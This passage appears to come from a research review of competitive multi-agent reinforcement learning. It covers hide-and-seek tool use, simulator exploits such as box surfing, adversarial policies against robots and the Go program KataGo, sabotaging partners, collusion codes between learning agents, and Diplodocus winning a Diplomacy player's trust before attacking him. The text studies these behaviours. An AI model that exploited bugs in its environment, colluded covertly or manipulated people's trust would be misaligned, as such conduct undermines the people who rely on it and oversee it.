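If the hiders run and the seekers chase, the hiders' best reply is to build a fort, which raises their total from −60 to 130. The seekers' best reply to a fort is to carry a ramp to it, which lowers the hiders' total to −40. The hiders' best reply is then to lock the ramps, the seekers' is to surf, and the hiders' last is to lock the boxes as well.

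Each skill is worth learning only once the other team has learned the one before it. A seeker that stops to fetch a ramp wastes time if the hiders are still running about in the open. Hiders that lock the ramps while seekers only chase lose 10 points, because they have less time for the fort. Hiders that tried locking ramps early would therefore tend to stop doing it, which explains why they didn't start with the most thorough defence.

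The invented table also shows how self-play can cycle instead of staying at the final stage. Once the hiders lock everything, surfing earns the seekers no more than chasing does. If the seekers went back to chasing, the hiders would do better to stop locking the ramps and spare boxes, and the seekers could then benefit from ramps again.

The hiders needed only about 10 million games to respond to ramps, whereas the seekers needed another 270 million to find surfing. A plausible reason is that the hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes, and only had to apply those skills to ramps. To surf, a seeker must fetch a box, place it beside a locked ramp, climb across, grab the box and steer it to the fort, and most of these actions earn no reward unless the whole sequence succeeds.

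During those 270 million games, the researchers suspected that the agents had finished developing. The hiders' strategy looked like part of an equilibrium, but the seekers could have done better with a strategy they hadn't yet found. A long stretch of stable play is therefore weak evidence that learning agents have reached a Nash equilibrium.

To test whether agents would learn such behaviour without opponents, Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same environment by rewarding them for reaching states they had rarely visited (count-based exploration). According to OpenAI's summary, these agents moved objects around with no apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. The comparison supports the claim that competition produced the organised tool use.

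### What the later stages depended on

Agents had the same incentive to lock the ramps in every training run under these rules, but whether they learned to do so depended heavily on batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update. With batches of 8,000 and 16,000, they never reached ramp defence within the number of games allowed. With batches of 32,000 or more, they needed roughly the same number of games regardless of batch size, although larger batches cut the training time considerably.

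A small batch gives a noisier estimate of which actions helped. Ramp defence may need a more precise estimate, because the hiders act during the preparation phase and benefit much later. As with the small networks in Gathering, the agents may have missed the strategy because their learning was limited, not because they lacked an incentive to use it. The small-batch runs might also have reached ramp defence with more games.

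The result also depended on the critic, which in the standard set-up could see the whole arena during training, including objects and agents hidden from the agent it was helping to train. When Baker and colleagues gave the critic only what the agent could see, the agents never progressed beyond ramp use. A hider inside a fort can't see whether a seeker is bringing a ramp, so a critic with the same limited view would have trouble predicting how safe the fort is. Full information during training may therefore have been necessary for the exclusion to develop, even though the trained agents acted without it.

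The six stages also depended on the variety of the arenas, not only on the reward. The standard environment varied features such as the number of objects and the layout of the walls from game to game. In the appendix, Baker and colleagues compare versions with different amounts of randomisation and find fewer stages when there is less of it. Perhaps agents in a nearly fixed arena settle on an arrangement that works only there and so have less reason to learn skills they can adapt, though the comparison doesn't establish this.

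Larger hider teams locked more boxes, by 25 percent in one comparison and 36 percent in another. This may be because extra hiders can divide the work and get more done in the 96 steps of preparation. A larger team may also have more reason to build a strong shelter, because the whole team gets −1 if a seeker sees even one hider. The counts fit both explanations. One test would be to lengthen the preparation phase for a small team and see whether it then locks as many boxes as a large one.

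### Measuring exclusion

According to OpenAI's summary, reward alone is a poor guide to what the agents have learned, because rewards may not change when both teams improve at the same rate. Measurements of how far objects move are also ambiguous, because they don't show where an agent moved a ramp or why.

Measuring ramp movement during the preparation phase avoids part of this problem, because only the hiders can move then. *AutoDIME* (2022), a paper about training a "teacher" program to choose useful environments for other agents, measured how far the ramp moved in a simpler version of the game. Movement over the whole game rises when seekers start using the ramp. When the hiders began dragging the ramp out of reach, movement during preparation rose, and so did their reward. The paper shows this progression for a single training run, but the measure separates ramp defence from ramp use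 better than a total count would.

In their appendix, Baker and colleagues describe a version of the game called the quadrant, in which a room takes up one corner of the arena and agents cannot lock the ramps. The hiders kept the ramps from the seekers by pulling them inside the room instead. This suggests that training favoured denying the seekers the tool, rather than the lock action itself.

Neither result comes from a deviation test. To measure the benefit of exclusion directly, an experimenter could take trained teams, put one ramp back within the seekers' reach after the preparation phase, and record how much reward the hiders lose. Repeating this with a useless object would control for the effect of moving an object mid-game.

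The results are weaker evidence of what the agents understood. OpenAI tested whether hide-and-seek training helped agents with other tasks involving memory and objects. The trained agents did modestly better than the comparison agents on many of these. They could place boxes precisely when building a fort, but couldn't use that skill in a new setting after a small amount of further training. OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills were tied to the situations where they learned them. A hider can therefore lock away a ramp without having a general idea of depriving an opponent of tools.

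### Exploits and variants

Another behaviour, like surfing, depended on the simulator. In early versions, the arena had no outer boundary. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run away backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then added boundary walls and the penalty for leaving the play area. Packt Hub, a technology site that reproduced OpenAI's descriptions of the exploits, reports that in rare cases hiders ran off with a box in this way.

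Other hiders found that they could remove a ramp altogether by pushing it into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This excludes seekers more completely than locking does, because they can still climb a locked ramp. Seekers also found an exploit that let them launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

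Dharna and colleagues treat surfing as the exploitation of a simulator bug, whereas Quanta Magazine presents it as an inventive use of tools. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the reward is the same whether agents use an object cleverly or exploit an error in the physics. But the classification affects how much we can conclude from the six stages. If the simulator had required agents to touch the ground to push themselves forward, box surfing in this form would have been impossible, and hiders would have had no reason to lock spare boxes against it. The last two stages are therefore evidence about this simulator more than about hide-and-seek in general. Ramp defence depends on a useful tool, a head start and somewhere to put the tool, which are much more ordinary features.

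The appendix also describes variants that add food to the game, and reports hiders trapping the seekers while they were still frozen. Trapping goes further than taking away a ramp because it restricts the opponents themselves, but both tactics rely on the seekers being unable to respond until the preparation phase ends.

### Replications and a version with a language model

Later experiments support the first four stages better than the last two. *AutoDIME* found all four in its simpler environment, with two hiders and two seekers. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also described four stages, in a game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. In the fourth stage, the hiders either moved the ramp into their room or pushed it far from the wall and locked it. In *SRL*, which used the larger environment with randomly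 placed walls, the hiders locked all the ramps before building their shelter.

None of these three descriptions includes surfing. Having fewer objects may have made surfing harder or less useful in the two simpler versions. *SRL* used the same range of boxes and ramps as the original, so the number of objects less easily explains why it reported only four stages, though the original agents learned to surf only after 380 million games. Ramp defence recurs across these experiments, despite changes in the size of the game and the method of training.

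One reason for doubt about the original work was the amount of practice involved. The agents played 380 million games of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion steps. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, questioned in Quanta Magazine whether such research aims to fit agents to one niche or to reproduce how people and higher animals solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The weak results on other tasks are some reason to take his question seriously.

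*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a very different kind of agent, OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-6 Astra, in a game with one hider and one seeker. The hider arranges the scene before the seeker takes its turn. The model receives images of the arena and acts by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, it reviews what happened and adds lessons to a written playbook, which it can consult in later rounds. Each role has its own playbook, which starts empty.

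Hiders built shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games), compared with about 25 million and 100 million games in the original experiment. The abstract presents the difference as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but the paper cautions against a direct comparison. The 2019 agents started with random networks, whereas GPT-6 Astra started with extensive knowledge of objects and tools. Its training data may well have included descriptions of the original experiment, which are widely available online. On the other hand, it had to work from images, while the earlier agents received the positions of visible objects directly.

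These results come from one recorded run. Chi and colleagues describe no tool use beyond shelters and ramps, and they don't report a hider locking or removing a ramp to keep it from the seeker. Their experiment does show that a pretrained agent can take just a few dozen games to reach the stage at which taking away the ramp would become useful.

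## Making the other player fail: adversarial policies, blocking and sabotaged partners

Hiders that lock away a ramp take an option from the seekers, who can still play as well as before with the options that remain. An agent can also win by making its opponent play badly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained agents that beat simulated robots this way, in some games without touching them.

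### Robots that fall over untouched

In You Shall Not Pass, one of the games Gleave and colleagues used, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins by preventing that. Other researchers had already trained agents for these games through self-play, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the policies of these agents, which they called victims, and trained a new opponent against each one.

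Because the victim was frozen, the new agent didn't face the moving target problem. It received a positive reward for winning, regardless of how it won, and a negative one for losing or drawing. Training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the victims' training.

The original blocker, trained through self-play, won 47 percent of its games against the runner. The new one won 86 percent. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues call this an adversarial policy because it wins by exploiting a weakness in one opponent rather than by playing well. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough.

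The result also shows that self-play had not reached a Nash equilibrium. If it had, no other blocker could have won more than 47 percent of games against the original runner.

The attack was less effective in simulated sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The agent could not win by lying down, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the agent won only 62 and 45 percent of games, fewer than opponents trained through self-play won.

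The adversarial agent won far less often when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the opponent's body makes up more of what the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe, while the four-legged robot's take 15. But a four-legged robot is harder to topple, which could also explain the lower win rate.

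### Hiding the blocker from the runner

The runner might have failed because of what it observed, or because the blocker was physically in its way. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues left the blocker's policy unchanged but replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker's win rate | Runner observes the blocker | Runner's information is fixed |
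|---|---|---|
| Original blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | about 1% |

Without information about its opponent, the runner did worse against the original blocker but won 99 percent of games against the adversarial one. The runner had therefore been losing because of how its own policy responded to the body on the ground, which was not much of an obstacle. This test changed only the suspected cause, as did the one in which Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in the harvest game.

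Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the original blocker unless its training included both. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, using a different method: they lay on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. Retraining seems to have fixed the original weakness but left the runner easy to beat by other means.

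### A superhuman Go program

The robots played worse than people would, so their weaknesses might have reflected poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger opponent, KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned through self-play. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

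The attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack won on a technicality by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9 percent of these games after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass in such positions and repeated the attack.

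This time the attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it while KataGo failed to respond to the threat. This cyclic attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

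Yet most amateurs can beat the attacker, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Human experts have also learned to use the cyclic attack, and it works against several other Go programs. The proofs that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in games like Go apply to idealised versions of the method. In practice, a program can become superhuman and still be far from an equilibrium.

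### Attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training, each time training a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Convolutional networks combine information from small patches of the board, which might have explained the trouble with large rings.

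Each defended program then faced an attacker trained specifically against it:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the cyclic attack. Human players find the variations minor and about equally easy to handle, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against more than 95 percent of the time, but later attackers still found ways to win.

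Training the defenders against a known attack took one-eighteenth of the computing power used to train the attackers. Finding enough different attacks to train against is the difficult part.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the nine-round defender, beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of a cyclic attack on KataGo's December 2023 version also fell with more search, from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536.

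That version of KataGo was also vulnerable to an unrelated "gift attack", in which it gave away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

In their 2025 conference paper, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that none of the defences withstood an attacker that adapted to them. Because the transformer was vulnerable too, they suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises against itself may rarely meet an opponent that aims for such rings, so it may not learn to judge them correctly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test a strong program trained in another way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while under attack.

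### Blocking in drone races

When an attacker trains against a frozen victim, only the attacker learns. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) instead trained two racing drones together in simulation, then flew the learned policies on real 32-gram quadcopters. A drone earned a reward of 10 for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for doing so while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. The reward also included small penalties for crashing and for sharp turning commands, but had no term for speed, overtaking or blocking.

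On the track with six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 before penalties, and the drone behind it earns 6 × 5 = 30, so the lead is worth 80 per lap. A drone that crashes loses only 2, plus whatever it would have earned afterwards. If one drone crashes, the other can earn the full 110 without hurrying, as long as it finishes. Discounting still gives it some reason to be quick, but it has much less reason to take risks than it did when it had a rival.

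The drones' speeds fit these incentives. In simulation, a drone racing a live rival averaged 5.9 metres per second and peaked at 9.9. When the rival had crashed, the drone averaged 5.3 and peaked at 8.7. The difference was largest at the final gate, which the drone passed at 8.3 metres per second against a live rival and 5.4 against a crashed one. Pasumarti and colleagues don't report how much these speeds varied between races, but the comparison does vary the relevant condition, which is whether the drone still has a rival to beat.

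The evidence for blocking is weaker because it consists of one illustrated manoeuvre from a real race. The leading drone, only slightly ahead, took a wide line into a gate, which forced its rival to the outside and into the gate's frame. When its opponent had crashed, the drone flew a safer line.

Pasumarti and colleagues interpret the wide line as a defence of the lead, and they may well be right. But drones also fly faster against a live rival, and a faster drone may swing wider whether or not anyone is behind it. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by comparing how often leaders swing wide when a rival is close behind and when it is far behind. They could also adapt the masking test by giving the leader a false position for its rival and measuring whether the leader's line changes.

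The real races also included an accidental version of an adversarial attack. A policy trained with a different reward, which lost to its other opponents, drew all three of its races against the competitively trained policy. The stronger policy crashed each time, twice when it was clearly ahead. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to opponent behaviour that the stronger policy had not met in training. Three races are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a weaker policy can make a stronger one fail just by being unfamiliar.

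### Partners that ruin a shared task

Adversarial training can also be used to prepare agents to work with unfamiliar partners. An adversary looks for partner behaviour that the agent handles badly, and the agent learns to cope with it. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain why this goes wrong when the two players' interests overlap. In one of their examples, the game below, the trainee chooses a row and the adversary a column. The trainee's payoff comes first.

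| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

Suppose training rewards the adversary only for lowering the trainee's payoff. The adversary can play C, D or E. Depending on that choice, the trainee gets 3, 0 or −1 if it plays A, and 1, 2 or −1 if it plays B. The adversary therefore always plays E, and the trainee learns nothing useful because it gets −1 either way. The adversary also gets −1, although C and D would never give it less than 0.

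Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own interests in the underlying game. To prevent it, they require the adversary to be rational for some partner, which means its policy must earn it the highest possible payoff against at least one policy the other player could choose. C passes because it is the best reply to A, and D passes because it is the best reply to B. E fails because it is never a best reply.

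The adversary can still look for weaknesses by answering A with D and B with C. The trainee's safest policy is now to play A a quarter of the time and B the rest:

- Against C, it averages ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5.
- Against D, it averages ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5.

The trainee can therefore guarantee itself 1.5, and it has something to learn from the adversary. Lauffer and colleagues report that training under the requirement settles on an even mixture of the two rational policies. If the adversary mixes C and D evenly, the trainee averages 1.5 whether it plays A or B.

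This requirement is hard to impose directly on neural networks, so Rational Policy Gradient, the paper's training method, uses an additional agent called a manipulator. The adversary trains with the manipulator and learns only to maximise its own payoff. The manipulator uses opponent shaping to try to make the adversary lower the trainee's payoff when the adversary and trainee play together. In the example, the manipulator can get the adversary to learn D by playing B, but nothing it does can make E the adversary's most profitable choice. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

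### Sabotage in the kitchen

Lauffer and colleagues found self-sabotage in larger games too. In Overcooked, two cooks share a reward for preparing and serving soup. An existing method called adversarial diversity tries to produce cooks with different strategies by training each policy to score well with a copy of itself and badly with other policies. In a small kitchen, these agents scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 with other policies. When paired with another policy, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not serve anything, and this blocking, rather than a different way of cooking, caused the low score.

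With Rational Policy Gradient, both scores were 240. This suggests that the small kitchen allows few truly incompatible strategies, and that sabotage had created almost all of the apparent diversity.

A partner can also cause a low score without sabotage. The same method found a rational partner that reduced the score of a cook trained through self-play from 240 to 4.6. The cook's policy worked only if both agents moved clockwise around the kitchen, and the new partner moved anticlockwise, so they got in each other's way. This weakness is useful to find because moving anticlockwise makes sense with a partner that does the same.

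Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that Rational Policy Gradient converges to rational policies, and the method made adversarial diversity about three times slower. Requiring the adversary to be rational also still allows some harmful behaviour. In their version of Chicken, the adversary always chooses the aggressive action, which earns it 1 and leaves a yielding partner with −1. This counts as rational because aggression is the best reply to a partner that yields.

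### How the reward relates to the harm

Sabotage is the objective when an agent is rewarded for lowering another's score, regardless of its own score in the game. This is true of the adversary that plays E and the cooks at the plate dispenser. The experimenters wanted robust or varied partners, but they rewarded agents for a partner's failure. The harm is therefore not emergent, although the cooks had to learn that standing in front of the plates would cause it.

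In a zero-sum game such as wrestling or Go, sabotage is a way to win, because one side can win only if the other loses. The reward is the same whether an agent outplays its opponent or makes it collapse, so training can produce whichever is easier to learn. Requiring the adversary to be rational doesn't rule out sabotage, because the adversary raises its own payoff by lowering its opponent's.

The apparent blocking in the drone race is a by-product of a reward for being ahead. Both drones can earn points, and holding up a rival is useful only if it protects the lead. Tagging in Gathering is similar, because it is useful only when it leaves more apples for the shooter.

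An action that hurts both players can separate these cases, because an agent that gains only by doing better itself should avoid it, while an agent rewarded for the other's failure may take it. No such action exists in a zero-sum game. Lauffer and colleagues ran a version of this test by adding a square to a coin-collecting game that reduced each player's reward by 0.1 for every step either of them stood on it. Agents trained with CoMeDi, an earlier method meant to prevent sabotage, learned to use the square when paired with a different policy, while agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient avoided it.

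## Two against one: coalitions in games with three or more players

Two players in a zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate. With three players, two can gain at the third's expense by cooperating, even though the payoffs still add up to zero. Such an alliance is fragile because each partner may gain even more by betraying the other.

### The alliance dilemma

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that remains between two players when the third player's policy is fixed.

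One of their examples is a game called Matching, in which three players divide a prize of 1. Each chooses one of two actions, here called red and blue. If all three agree, each gets a third. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half each. (Subtracting a third from every payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.) Suppose the third player stubbornly chooses red every time. The other two then face this game:

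| | Other chooses blue | Other chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| **Red** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If both choose blue, they shut out the stubborn player and get half the prize each. But a player who chooses blue gets nothing if its partner chooses red. This is a dilemma of fear, because red is never worse than blue and is better whenever the partner might choose red. Hughes and colleagues simulated two policy-gradient learners in this position, and both ended up choosing red from every starting point except the alliance.

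Another game, Odd One Out, creates a dilemma of greed. A player who chooses differently from the other two takes the whole prize. If one stubborn player always chooses red, each of the others wants to be the only one to choose blue, but if both do, the stubborn player wins everything. Two partners following the same policy would do best to choose blue a quarter of the time, which would earn them 3/8 of the prize each on average. Instead, the learners tended towards both always choosing blue and earning nothing, although their path was sensitive to their starting point.

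To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of this kind, with three players and two actions. They tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, ranging from always choosing one action to always choosing the other. In 54 percent of the games, at least one of those policies created an alliance dilemma. Because one policy was enough for a game to count, this figure doesn't show that dilemmas usually arise.

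### Gifts and contracts

The researchers then trained agents on a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, all of their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The game ends when nobody has any chips of their own colour left. Whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

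If everyone always discards, all three finish with no chips and each gets 1/3 of the prize. Two players who exchange chips get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing. But if one gives a chip and the other gives nothing back, the receiver wins the whole prize and the giver gets nothing. So if the third player always discards, the other two face a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone also knows when the game will end, which undermines cooperation just as a known last round does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

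Independent actor-critic agents, which had memory of the game so far, soon stopped giving chips altogether, so play ended in a three-way draw in all but the earliest part of training. To check whether the agents were able to learn to trade, Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a programmed bot that copied the gifts of one of the learners. That learner then learned to give chips to the bot, and the two drew for first place. The agents could evidently learn to trade with a partner that was certain to reciprocate, but they did not become such partners for one another.

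To address this, the researchers let agents sign contracts. At each step, an agent could name a partner, an action it promised to take and an action it wanted in return. If two agents made matching offers, both had to carry them out. Agents got no extra reward for signing. When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two reliably tied for first place and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and rewards during training became much more erratic. Agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

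In a milder version, agents could break a contract but lost 1 if they had not kept their promise within six steps. The whole prize is only 1, so an agent that broke a contract and won outright would end up with 0 instead of the 1/2 it would get by keeping to the alliance. Agents still had trouble learning to use these contracts. Early in training, they acted almost at random and often failed to keep promises, so they learned that signing led to penalties. Hughes and colleagues had to force them to propose randomly chosen contracts part of the time. The agents first signed contracts to discard chips, which they were already doing, and only later signed contracts to exchange gifts. They also gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts.

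These alliances were emergent in that nobody told the agents to form them or chose their partners, but they depended on a means of enforcement that the experimenters supplied.

### Displacing a third player in rock-paper-scissors

Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021), in *Winning at Any Cost*, looked for coalitions in a zero-sum, three-player version of rock-paper-scissors. A player who beats both opponents gains 2, and each opponent loses 1. When two players beat the third with the same move, they gain 0.5 each and the third loses 1. If all three moves are the same or all three are different, everyone gets 0.

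Two allies can exploit these rules by never making the same move, which prevents the third player from ever winning 2. Suppose they choose at random among the three possible pairs of different moves, and the third player chooses rock:

- If the allies play rock and paper, paper beats both rocks and the third player loses 1.
- If they play rock and scissors, the two rocks beat scissors and the third player gains 0.5.
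- If they play paper and scissors, all three moves differ and nobody gains.

The third player loses 1/6 of a point per round on average. The result is the same for paper and scissors, so no strategy can avoid the loss, not even random play. Over a 300-round episode, the expected loss is 50 points.

The allies must coordinate to do this, because their moves must always differ from each other but remain unpredictable to the third player. If one always plays rock and the other always plays scissors, the third player can learn to play rock and gain 0.5 every round.

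The agents were deep Q-networks, trained for 100 episodes per run. In one version of the experiment, Schlechtinger and colleagues privately passed one agent's chosen move to a second agent as an extra, unlabelled input to its network. After about five episodes, the second agent had learned to avoid its partner's move. The pair then earned more than the third agent, which rarely got a win worth 2 over the next 30 episodes. But after about 45 episodes, average rewards had returned to roughly zero.

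In another version, the pair had no signal, but the experimenters changed their reward. Both agents received 1 whenever the third failed to win and −1 whenever it won. The pair again gained an advantage after about five episodes, which was clearest between episodes 20 and 40 and then faded. In the terms used for adversarial training, harming the third agent was the pair's objective, so the displacement was not emergent. The version with the signal is better evidence of an emergent coalition because each agent still earned only its own payoff, although the experimenters decided who could communicate with whom.

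It isn't clear why the advantage faded, but the third agent may have learned to respond. When Schlechtinger and colleagues replaced it with a player that moved at random and so could not adapt, the pair with the signal did slightly better in later episodes, which fits this explanation. However, the pair did worse in the first 40 episodes. The researchers think they could have prolonged the advantage by adjusting the learning settings.

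Schlechtinger and colleagues also claim that all three agents colluded in runs with neither a signal nor a changed reward. From about episode 40, the agents alternated between moves in recognisable patterns, and each averaged a reward close to zero. The researchers interpret this as cooperation to avoid losses.

This claim is weak. The three rewards add up to zero in every round, so the group's average profit would be zero however hard the agents competed. Individual averages near zero show only that no agent was winning consistently, as we would also expect from three evenly matched competitors. The three agents also have nothing to gain as a group by colluding. A price cartel can raise its members' joint profit because customers outside the group pay for it, but this game has nobody outside the group.

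Another, simpler explanation for the patterns is that Q-learning agents cannot deliberately randomise, so they will produce regularities whether or not they are cooperating. The paper reports no deviation test, which would have shown whether agents punished another agent for breaking its pattern.

### Recognising a partner by its moves

Allies without a private channel can still communicate through their moves in the game. Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, studied this in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Two players who both cooperated got 3 points each, and two who both defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Each player met every other player once, without knowing who it was facing or seeing any other match. The player with the highest total received everyone's points, and the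 rest received nothing.

Two Q-learning agents entered as a team and split any winnings equally. Their opponents were five fixed strategies:

- one that always cooperates;
- one that always defects;
- tit-for-tat;
- tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row;
- a "grudge" strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

A learner could beat these opponents without a partner by defecting in the last round, so Goodman gave the learning agents a handicap of 3 points per opponent.

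In the winning teams, the agents took different roles, which Goodman calls master and servant. The master defected in the first round of a match and cooperated in the second. Four of the five fixed strategies start by cooperating and the fifth never cooperates, so this opening identified the master. From then on, the servant cooperated with the master even when the master defected, and defected against other opponents often enough to keep them from winning.

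Each time the master defected on the servant, the team earned 5 points instead of the 6 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. But all 5 went to the master, and the team needed only one member to finish first. Recognition was mostly one-sided, because the master played the same way against the servant as against tit-for-two-tats and so didn't need to tell them apart.

The servant treated the master differently from every other opponent, which is fairly strong evidence of a learned code. The code was also surprisingly consistent across training runs. Goodman ran the training 20 times and combined masters and servants from different runs. He reports that 85 percent of cases produced at least one combination that won the tournament, and that in 58 percent of those cases both possible combinations did. This consistency may be due as much to the opponents as to the agents. All the teams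 trained against the same five strategies, which left few openings that were distinctive and sacrificed little, so agents trained against other opponents might not recognise each other.

The agents developed the code and the roles themselves, but their alliance was built into the game. The partners shared the prize, so neither could gain by betraying the other, and the alliance dilemma did not arise.

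### Diplomacy and the need for human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which alliances matter at every stage and nobody can enforce them. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins outright by holding 18. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and a player who never receives this support will struggle to win. In a draw, the players split 100 percent of the score according to how many centres they hold, so the average score is about 14 percent.

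In "no-press" Diplomacy, players cannot send messages and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained through self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, a single DORA agent did no better than average among agents trained on human data, but a single agent trained on human data lost badly among copies of DORA. Self-play had apparently led DORA to workable conventions that other players did not share.

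Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, dealt with this by tying self-play to human behaviour. They first trained a policy, τ, to imitate human players. Their agent, Diplodocus, then chose a policy π to maximise

expected reward − λ · D(π, τ)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from the imitation policy, and λ sets how much that departure costs. When planning, Diplodocus assumed that players' values of λ varied, and it used a very low value for its own moves. In effect, it expected many players to follow human habits more closely than it did itself.

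The researchers compared agents that used human data in different ways by having them play against a mixed population of Diplomacy programs:

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point for training only | 15% |
| Diplodocus (two versions) | Imitation policy throughout training and play | 28% and 29% |

Starting from human play was not enough, because later self-play led DNVI away from it. The agents also used different planning algorithms, so human data may not explain the entire gap. Still, the pattern was similar in a tournament of 200 games, each played by one agent and six of the 62 human participants. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent and ranked first and third, while DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd of 43. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human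 players.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a later Diplomacy agent, told Dharna and colleagues how Diplodocus won his trust and then attacked him. It played Italy and he played Austria. Early in the game it moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate, began working with it and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

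The account shows that Diplodocus's moves worked as a signal, because they led Zijlstra, an expert player, to change his behaviour. It is much less certain that Diplodocus was preparing a betrayal. It recalculated its policy every turn, so it may have supported Zijlstra while that looked worthwhile and attacked once he had given it an opening. Diplodocus may have learned the signal from human play, where such orders are a recognised way to show goodwill. Replaying the position many times, with Austria exposed in some games and well defended in others, would show how far the attack depended on the opening. Repeating the games without the supporting orders would show whether those orders helped Diplodocus.

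### An honest negotiator that stays silent

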